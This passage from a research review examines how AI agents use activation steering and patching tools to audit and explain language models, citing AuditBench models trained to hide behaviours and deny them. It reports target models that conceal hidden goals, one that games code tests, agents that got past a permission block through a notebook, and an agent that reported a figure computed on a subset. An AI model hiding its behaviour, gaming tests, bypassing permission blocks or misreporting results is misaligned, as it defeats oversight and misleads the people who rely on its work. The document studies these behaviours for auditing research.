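5. Test each claim separately: that the score changes, that it changes more than under the controls, that reversing the vector reverses the change, and that the model's answers improve.
6. Before reporting that a vector has no specific effect, insert artificial directions with a known effect and see whether the test detects them.

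Luo and colleagues applied this to a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. On 128 questions, the vector raised a logit score for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 on average, and the reversed vector lowered it by 3.90. Purely random directions at the same dose changed it by 1.12 on average, 26.5 percent as much. An agent that compared the vector only with an unmodified baseline would have attributed the whole 4.23 to the concept.

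They compared the vector with three kinds of directions, 320 of each. Two vectors have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Control directions | Effect that 95% stayed below | Number that beat the real vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions in which activations vary | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
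| Rebuilt from the same example pairs with labels swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The real vector failed the comparison with swapped labels. Four controls did at least as well as the real vector, so the p-value was (1 + 4)/321, or 0.016, above the limit of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

But all four had cosines above 0.8 with the real vector, so they were nearly copies of it. Swapping labels doesn't reliably remove a concept. In the extreme case where every example pair has the same difference $d$, any random swap gives a positive or negative multiple of $d$, or zero if the pairs cancel exactly. Luo and colleagues kept their original verdict, but a tool that uses swapped labels should also return the cosines, so that the agent can tell whether a control it failed to beat was nearly a copy of the real vector.

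A vector that beats every random direction may not be the only one that works. Directions with a cosine similarity of around 0.3 to the real vector had 73 percent of its effect. The agent can therefore claim that the vector works better than unrelated directions, but not that it is the model's only direction for sycophancy.

On seven of the 128 questions, the score moved the wrong way by at least 1.5, which the average did not show. In a further experiment with two models and two scoring methods, the vector raised the score for correcting a user who was wrong in all four combinations, but in three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right. The vector may simply make the models contradict people. An agent can check for this by including prompts where its explanation predicts the opposite result.

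Raj also used random directions with matched KL divergence, and found average effects close to zero across 109 settings. The apparent conflict with SteerCheck is probably due to Raj's scoring, which counted movement in the intended direction and covered steering each behaviour both up and down. A disturbance that always raises a score would count as a gain when steering up and a loss when steering down, so the two would largely cancel. A tool should therefore return the range of the random effects as well as their average.

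Fitting 320 directions for every call would be slow. The strength of a purely random direction depends on the layer, positions and dose rather than the concept under test, so the tool can fit 20 random directions once for each combination of those settings and reuse them. With 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05, which is enough for exploration but not for a final claim.

### Budgets

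The agent in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* has to find out what a model's recent training was about. It has separate tools for old and new steered text:

- `get_steering_samples` returns stored pairs of steered and unsteered replies to 20 fixed prompts, and is free.
- `generate_steered` steers the model on prompts that the agent writes, and costs one interaction per sample.
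- `ask_model` sends a prompt to the models from before and after the training, without steering, and costs one interaction per prompt.

In the main experiments, agents with access to the steering results had a budget of either zero or five interactions and a limit of 15 turns. A message that the software can't parse uses up a turn. After every message, the software reports how many interactions and turns remain, so the agent can plan its last tests.

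Stored samples that don't count against the budget help an agent form a first hypothesis, and deducting from the budget for new samples encourages it to think before testing. But deducting for each sample also discourages repetition and controls. An agent with five interactions could use them all on one steered prompt and still have only a rough idea of how often a behaviour occurs. If a random direction and a reversed vector each took another interaction, it would probably leave them out. A better rule is to deduct one unit per question, with a fixed number of samples and all the default controls included.

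The agent's instructions tell it to use most or all of its interaction budget and not to answer until it has confirmed its hypotheses, although it may answer "Inconclusive" and explain what is missing. An optimistic agent could meet the demand for confirmation by treating an ambiguous reply as support. It would be safer to require at least one test that could prove the hypothesis wrong.

Part of the budget should go to a final test on new prompts, with the settings fixed in advance. When Raj did this, the steering effects barely changed, averaging 0.125 on the data used to choose the settings and 0.124 on new data. The evidence that steering did little harm was weaker on the new data. Of 24 settings chosen under a limit of 1 percentage point of lost accuracy, only nine passed the tests of both effect and harm. A tool could keep some prompts hidden from the agent and allow one final test on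 them per hypothesis.

The server that runs the target model should enforce these limits. Goodfire has seen agents hit a permission block when trying to install software, then realise they could install it through the notebook instead. An agent with a second route to the target model could get around a budget in the same way.

### What to record

In one project that Bai and colleagues checked, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms, but a rerun gave 0.72. The agent had calculated its figure on only a subset of the examples. A complete record would have made this obvious without a rerun.

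Each result should come with:

- the target model's exact version and the version of the intervention software;
- the operation, written as a formula, and how the agent or tool built the vector;
- the layers and positions, with the text of the token at each position;
- the strength, its unit and the raw number that the software used;
- every prompt in full, including any system prompt;
- the random seed, sampling temperature, length limit and number of samples;
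- the result of every control.

The record should contain what the software ran as well as what the agent typed. In *Narrow Finetuning*, a layer given as a whole number is counted from zero, while one given as a decimal between 0 and 1 is a fraction of the model's depth. So 1 selects the second layer and 1.0 selects the end of the model. Some programs shorten 1.0 to 1 when they pass it on, which would select the wrong layer.

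Good records also make new analyses possible. Luo and colleagues discovered the overlap in their label-swapped controls only after the experiment. Because they had recorded the seed, they could rebuild all 960 control directions and compare them with the real vector without running the model again. They also kept their failed and abandoned runs.

The tool should write the record itself. In MAIA, the agent chooses what to keep in the log. The tool should also count the calls made for each hypothesis, so that a reader can tell a first attempt from the best of 20. Haklay and colleagues point out that the output of interpretability agents can vary substantially between runs, so rerunning the whole agent can't replace the record. A saved call lets a reviewer repeat the same experiment even if a new run of the agent would have chosen a different one.

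### Error messages

Bai and colleagues observed that agents often recover from a missing key or a wrong array shape by listing the valid keys or inspecting the shapes. A good error message saves them this step. For the Italy prompt in GPT-2 small, and an SAE with 24,576 features, a tool could return messages like these:

| Request | Message |
|---|---|
| Layer 12 | Layer 12 does not exist. This model has layers 0 to 11. |
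| Position 9 | The prompt has six tokens: 0 "The", 1 " capital", 2 " city", 3 " of", 4 " Italy", 5 " is". |
| Score for " New York" | This is two tokens, " New" and " York". Choose one, or ask for the score of the whole answer. |
| Feature 30,000 | This SAE has features 0 to 24,575. |

Each error message should also state that no experiment ran and that the budget is unchanged. The tool shouldn't replace an invalid value with the nearest valid one, because the agent would get a plausible result for an experiment it didn't request. Invalid calls can still count towards the turn limit, which stops an agent from repeating the same mistake forever.

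Some valid requests need a warning, such as multiplying a feature that is inactive at the chosen position. Without the warning, the agent may take the zero effect as evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

### An illustrative call

The call below tests whether a "Germany minus Italy" vector makes GPT-2 small favour "Berlin" over "Rome". The function and all the results are invented. The vector is the average difference in activations between prompts about Germany and prompts about Italy, taken over 20 pairs that exclude the test prompt. The neighbouring vector uses France in place of Germany.

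```python
steer_with_controls(
    prompts=["The capital city of Italy is"],
    vector="germany_minus_italy",
    neighbour="france_minus_italy",
    layer=9,
    position=-1,
    dose=0.10,                     # KL divergence on neutral prompts
    tokens=[" Rome", " Berlin"],
)
```

```text
ILLUSTRATION: INVENTED RESULTS

Logits                 Rome   Berlin   Difference   Change
Unmodified              5.0     2.0        3.0
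Germany minus Italy     3.4     3.6       -0.2       -3.2
Reversed vector         6.1     1.2        4.9       +1.9
France minus Italy      3.5     2.4        1.1       -1.9
20 random (average)     4.8     2.1        2.7       -0.3
20 random (range of change): -1.1 to +0.4
Coherent continuations: 9 of 10 steered, 9 of 10 unmodified

Record 0007 (third call for this hypothesis)
Model:      openai-community/gpt2, revision a1b2c3d
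Software:   nnsight 0.8.4
Operation:  h + 11.4 v, where v has length 1
Place:      residual stream after layer 9, position 5 (" is")
Dose:       KL 0.10, next token, neutral prompt set A (48 prompts)
Vectors:    average of 20 prompt pairs each, saved with record
Sampling:   seed 17, temperature 1, 10 texts of 40 tokens
Budget:     1 unit used, 11 left
```

The random directions changed the logit difference by at most 1.1, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain a change of 3.2. Reversing the vector also reversed the effect.

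The French vector gives the most useful comparison. It lowered the logit for "Rome" by 1.5, almost as much as the German vector did, so this drop probably comes from subtracting Italy. But it raised the logit for "Berlin" by only 0.4, compared with 1.6 for the German vector. This is some evidence that the German vector specifically promotes Germany's capital. The agent has tested only one prompt, so its next call should use the same settings on differently worded questions about capitals.

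## How agents perform when given these calls

The most direct way to test a steering call is to have the same agent investigate the same models with and without it. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with AuditBench, and the agent performed clearly worse with one of their two steering vectors.

### Steering against ordinary chat in AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 target models because the researchers trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. To create a behaviour, they used either 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrate it, or 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to confess to it, using one of two methods. The milder method shows the model examples of evasive replies, and the tougher one also penalises confessions.

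The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It works until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if a language model grades any of the ten as correct. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
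| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations with the target | 30.9% |
| Batches of replies with prefilled opening words | 51.6% |
| Batches of simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Batches of raw text completions | 58.0% |

With this many runs, the 13-point drop from honesty steering is too large to be luck. Steering with the other vector, built from opening words that draw out confessions, did better, beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. This is weak evidence that the vector helps, because a useless tool would beat chat on about seven by chance.

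The three best tools don't read or change the target's activations. They are the batch tools, for which a helper model writes varied inputs. The raw text completions have no chat formatting, so the target continues a document instead of answering as an assistant.

Whether tools that read or change activations helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained on documents with the milder method, chat alone succeeded 40.2 percent of the time, and the five activation tools averaged 46.9 percent. Honesty steering was 11 points below chat on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 percent. On models with the tougher training, the five tools averaged 3 to 4 points below chat.

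The tools also could not improve results much on some behaviours, because the agent usually identified them through chat alone. For example, it identified the animal welfare behaviour, in which the model withholds information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 chat-only runs. The totals include the 12 models that the researchers used to develop their tools, which probably favours the tools over chat.

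### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output without an agent. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read all the output in a single prompt and made ten guesses. Another test used the same judge that was used to tune the tools, which was given the true behaviour. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

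Agents don't use the tools enough. In two thirds of runs with a plain text-completion tool, the agent never called it. The agent with this plain version succeeded in only about 15 percent of runs on behaviours that the batch version reliably revealed. Agents with a prefilling tool often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

Underuse can't explain the honesty steering result, because the steering call replaces ordinary chat. The agent can't avoid a misleading vector the way it can ignore a tool it doesn't need.

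The second cause is misleading output. It fits honesty steering well, because the agent pursued the steered targets' false confessions instead of asking more productive questions. The test with the informed judge could not reveal this problem. Suppose 20 percent of steered replies point to the real behaviour and 40 percent confess to something false. The judge knows the answer and counts only the 20 percent, so the tool looks useful, but an agent that doesn't know the answer gets twice as many false leads as true ones.

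Petri's summaries distracted the agent in a similar way. In runs where it read them, it questioned the target about a third as often as an agent with chat alone. In half of those runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised.

The third cause is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. One target writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. An SAE tool showed the agent features about input and output formats in programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Another model gets more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this change directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

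### A new honesty vector and two conditional rules

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) got much better results on some of the same models, using a different honesty vector, layer, strength and rule for applying the vector.

The original vector came from one pair of texts, while the new one comes from 50 scenarios. In each scenario, the system prompt describes something the model did wrong in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user then asks about it. Each scenario has two system prompts that differ only in whether the closing instruction tells the model to report truthfully or to deflect. Llama 3.3 70B itself wrote the replies under both prompts.

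The researchers averaged the activations over each reply and trained a simple classifier to distinguish honest replies from dishonest ones using these averages. The classifier supplies a unit direction $v$ and a threshold $m$. It labels a token dishonest if the projection of the token's activation $h$ onto this direction, $\rho = h \cdot v$, is below $m$.

Both new rules change only the tokens below the threshold. Steer-to-Target-Projection moves them to a fixed target $s$:

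$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (s - \rho)\,v \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection moves them across the threshold, by an amount that depends on how far below it they were:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,v \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a token ends up as far above the threshold as it was below it. The table compares both rules with ordinary steering, using invented numbers: a threshold of 5, a target of 9, $\alpha = 1$ for the mirror rule, and a fixed addition of 4.

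| Level before steering | Fixed addition | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 4.5 | 8.5 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The target rule is conditional clamping. Unlike ordinary clamping, it never changes tokens above the threshold, so it can't lower a token that is already above the target.

The experiments used much stronger settings than this example. The target was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest replies, and the mirror rule used $\alpha = 4$, which would move a token from 2 below the threshold to 14 above it. The researchers steered at layer 26, compared with layer 40 in the original tool.

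They also found that the effect depends on whether the tool steers the prompt. When a system prompt told the model to deceive, its honesty score was 24 out of 100. The target rule raised the score to 77 when it covered every token, but only to 42 when it covered just the reply. A designer who steers only the reply to preserve coherence could lose most of the effect.

### What the new AuditBench figures show

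Herbster and colleagues tested an investigator with the new steering tool on the AuditBench models trained on synthetic documents. The table shows their results alongside those of Sheshadri and colleagues for the same kind of model.

| Tool | Herbster and colleagues | Sheshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42–44% | 40.2% (milder training) |
| Original honesty steering | 35–39%, quoted from the benchmark | About 29% (milder training) |
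| New honesty steering | 83–91% | Not tested |
| Batches of raw text completions | Not tested | 86.6% (milder), 82.6% (tougher) |

The fairest comparison is with Herbster and colleagues' own figure for no steering. If the same investigator produced both results, the new tool roughly doubled the discovery rate. Their figures aren't comparable with the overall rates of 35.5 and 22.3 percent, which also cover models trained on transcripts. Those models are harder to audit, and Herbster and colleagues did not test them.

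Comparisons with the original tool are less certain. The two figures for that tool don't match, perhaps because one comes from an earlier version of AuditBench. Herbster and colleagues also don't name the investigator model or give the number of runs in their description of the test, so a stronger agent could account for part of the improvement. They call the result a confession rate in their discussion, although AuditBench measures confession and discovery separately.

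On these models, the new vector improves steering only to about the level of text completion, the best black-box tool. This result doesn't show that an auditor needs access to the model's internals.

The test also can't show which change was responsible. Herbster and colleagues credit both the new rules and the new data, but they didn't run ordinary steering, which adds a fixed vector, with the new vector on AuditBench. They did run it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The share of honest answers on MASK rose from 53.6 percent to 77.1 percent with ordinary steering, 81.2 percent with the target rule and 75.5 percent with the mirror rule. If AuditBench works the same way, most of the gain came from the vector, layer and strength.

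The mirror version of the conditional rules has a clearer advantage in avoiding damage. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 82.2 percent without steering and 78.9 percent with the mirror rule. A fixed addition lowered accuracy by about 13 points. The target rule lowered it by about 16, because it also moved the many neutral tokens that fell below the threshold. The mirror rule also did well on AuditBench, so severe damage to the target model is unlikely to explain the high discovery rates.

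The new vector may still produce false confessions. In every training scenario, the honest reply admits a failure, so the vector may mix honesty with confession, as the old one may have. Every AuditBench target has a hidden behavior, so the discovery rate can't measure how often steering would mislead an auditor about a model without one.

### Agents that explain circuits

Haklay and colleagues ran the closest test for patching. Their agent explained the heads and MLPs in six circuits that human researchers had already described. They compared it with a one-shot system that used the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, to read a fixed set of results and write an explanation without running anything. Those results covered ten prompts and included patching with randomly chosen counterfactuals. GPT-5 then judged which of the published roles each explanation matched.

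Over 6,382 tool calls, the agent showed no consistent advantage over the one-shot system. Both could run patching experiments, or at least read their results, so the comparison tests the value of letting the agent choose its own experiments, which added little by this measure.

The published roles are an imperfect standard for grading agents. Human researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. An agent that correctly reported a mixed pattern could lose marks.

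Memorisation is a more serious problem. Claude Opus 4.1 could recite one of the circuits, but during the analysis it never said it recognised the task and mostly avoided the published terms, so a reader of the transcripts would have had little reason to suspect memorisation. GPT-5, the judge, also knew the circuit. For another task, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism close to the published one without running an experiment.

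In the test with scrambled results, Haklay and colleagues mixed each one with a randomly rearranged copy:

$$\text{result shown} = (1 - \alpha) \times \text{original} + \alpha \times \text{scrambled}$$

The accuracy of both the agent and the one-shot system fell sharply only once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so neither was simply reciting what it remembered. Memory isn't needed to explain why lower values had little effect. Mixing an attention weight of 0.8 equally with a random weight of 0.02 gives 0.41, which probably still stands out. But the test covered only the circuit that Claude could recite, and it can't rule out that memory helped the model interpret the results.

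Haklay and colleagues also tried a score that needs no published answers. They swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Swapping heads with the same function should change the predictions very little, so a good explanation should group those heads together. Across five tasks, the agent's groups had better average scores than the one-shot system's on two and worse scores on three, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The agent's lack of an advantage is therefore not just a result of flawed human labels.

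*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) found that interventions help an agent explain circuits it can't have memorised. The study used 84 small transformers that other researchers had built to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. Its agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes what it does and writes code to test the idea by ablation or patching. If the test refutes the idea, HyVE tries again, up to three times.

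The table shows how often HyVE correctly described the whole task, with and without the causal tests.

| Model running the agent | With causal tests | Without causal tests | Code runs without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 69% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 65% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 25% | 24% | 62% |

The tests helped most when the agent could run them. Human raters judged GPT-5.4's test plans the best of the four, but almost half of its code failed, often because of wrong array shapes, misused library functions or miscounted token positions. Giving the agent tested intervention functions would prevent many of these errors. The two sets of results are compatible because Khan and colleagues removed the interventions altogether, while Haklay and colleagues removed only the agent's control over them.

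Without a fixed procedure, an agent may not intervene at all. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It made a causal intervention in only 15 of them. In 12 it relied on observation, and in four it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the target model. It still described the whole task correctly 76.7 percent of the time, as often as HyVE did with Sonnet 4.6, but its descriptions of individual components were worse.

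A harder test used ten components that Llama 3 8B uses, or appears to use, to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done best on the small transformers, got one right and seven wrong, because it often treated patterns in the logit lens as causes. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the result shows that an agent risks describing a component wrongly when it accepts a suggestive reading without a convincing intervention.

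### A score that ignored steering

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared their feature-explaining agent with Delphi, which doesn't run experiments, and with human experts, who could test prompts and steer. On 27 SAE features, the agent's explanations scored 81.6 percent on average, Delphi's 83.8 percent and the experts' 67.6 percent. The agent and Delphi each had the best explanation for 13 features, and the experts had the best for one.

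Two of the three measures in this average test whether a language model can use the explanation to predict which sentences or tokens activate the feature. The agent's steering tool instead shows how the feature affects the target's output. The agent rarely used it because the results didn't improve its score.

The score could even penalise a causal explanation. A human expert wrote that one feature anticipates a next word related to applications. This explanation scored 55 percent on predicting which sentences activate the feature, while Delphi's description of the input texts scored 85.5 percent. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 percent of the features they examined are better described by their effect on the output.

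As its instructions were revised, the agent wrote explanations more and more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both. These results show that the agent had little reason to investigate causes, though low scores don't prove that the human explanations were right. A fairer score would also measure whether an explanation predicts which words become more likely when the tool strengthens the feature.

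The agents in SAEScientist-Bench had the opposite problem, because the benchmark scored steering but gave them no tool for it.

### Agents that start with finished results

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports the largest advantage for an agent with steering results. The agent, based on GPT-5, investigated 33 models. It received stored pairs of steered and unsteered replies, along with lists of tokens from the logit lens and from Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt and records which tokens the model then predicts.

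A grader scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 2 usually meaning that the agent had identified the general subject of the training.

| Agent | Interactions allowed | Models with an average grade of at least 2 | Models with an average grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Even with no interactions, the agent did far better than one that could send 50 prompts. Most of the benefit therefore came from results the software had prepared, and the agent's own experiments added a little more. The comparison doesn't separate the steered text from the token lists, so we can't tell from it how well steering would work alone.

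This task also suits steering better than AuditBench does. The vector is the difference between the model's activations before and after training, so it can contain the subject the agent must identify. An honesty vector at best makes the target more likely to talk about that subject. The method requires access to the model from before training, and it relies on the training being unusually narrow. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

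Anthropic described another investigator in a 2025 post about agents that audit models. This agent found the hidden goal of one specially trained model in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42 percent. Anthropic lists chat, data analysis and interpretability tools but doesn't say whether the agent could steer. The results therefore support combining independent runs but don't show whether intervention calls help.

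*Would this change your answer?* tested tools that read activations without changing them. Claude Opus 4.8 saw a transcript and had to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the target's behaviour. The researchers knew the answer because they had made the edit and sampled 30 new replies. None of the three tools improved Claude's predictions over reading the transcript alone.

The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the transcript, but they almost never showed that one caused the other. The researchers recommend checking causal claims by changing the prompt or the activations. They didn't give the agent an intervention call, so its value on this task remains untested. For many of these questions, editing the prompt and sampling again would be simpler than steering.

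### Three explanations for the weak results

Poor vectors or settings best explain why honesty steering failed. Both AuditBench steering tools used the same agent, layer and type of call, and differed only in the vector and its strength. One did far worse than chat, while the other beat chat on slightly more than half of the behaviours. Discovery rates were also much higher with a new vector and new settings, which supports this explanation. But it doesn't apply to the patching agents, which had no vector or strength to choose.

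Poor tool use by agents explains more of the other results. The AuditBench agent did much better when a helper model wrote its inputs, and HyVE gained little from good test plans when its code failed. The two problems can also make each other worse. The honesty-steered target confessed to different faults in different conversations. A careful investigator might have noticed this and discounted the confessions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 often followed them.

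The choice of evaluation explains why some agents had little use for causal evidence. This is clearest for Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, and Claude Code's tie with HyVE on the overall task shows that an agent can answer correctly without running any test. The choice of evaluation explains less about AuditBench. Auditors there are scored on finding the hidden behaviour, so evidence from an ordinary conversation counts as much as evidence from steering if it leads to the right answer. Because the scoring favours neither, it can't explain why honesty steering did worse than chat.

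Most of these agents ran on models weaker than the best of late 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at release, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 date from 2025. Newer models may write more reliable code and be harder to mislead, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful tool design may matter less as agents improve. But a better agent can't fix a vector that mixes honesty with confession, or a score that doesn't account for causes. A better agent may also have memorised more published circuits, which would make tests like Haklay and colleagues' harder to interpret.

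AuditBench could help separate the effect of the vector from that of the agent, because its models and investigator are public. A researcher could test the old and new honesty vectors with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and a stronger current model, using the same layer, rule and number of runs. The test should also include some targets with no hidden behaviour. The vector would be the main problem if the old one still lowered the stronger model's success rate, but if the loss disappeared, Haiku's handling of false confessions would be the better explanation.
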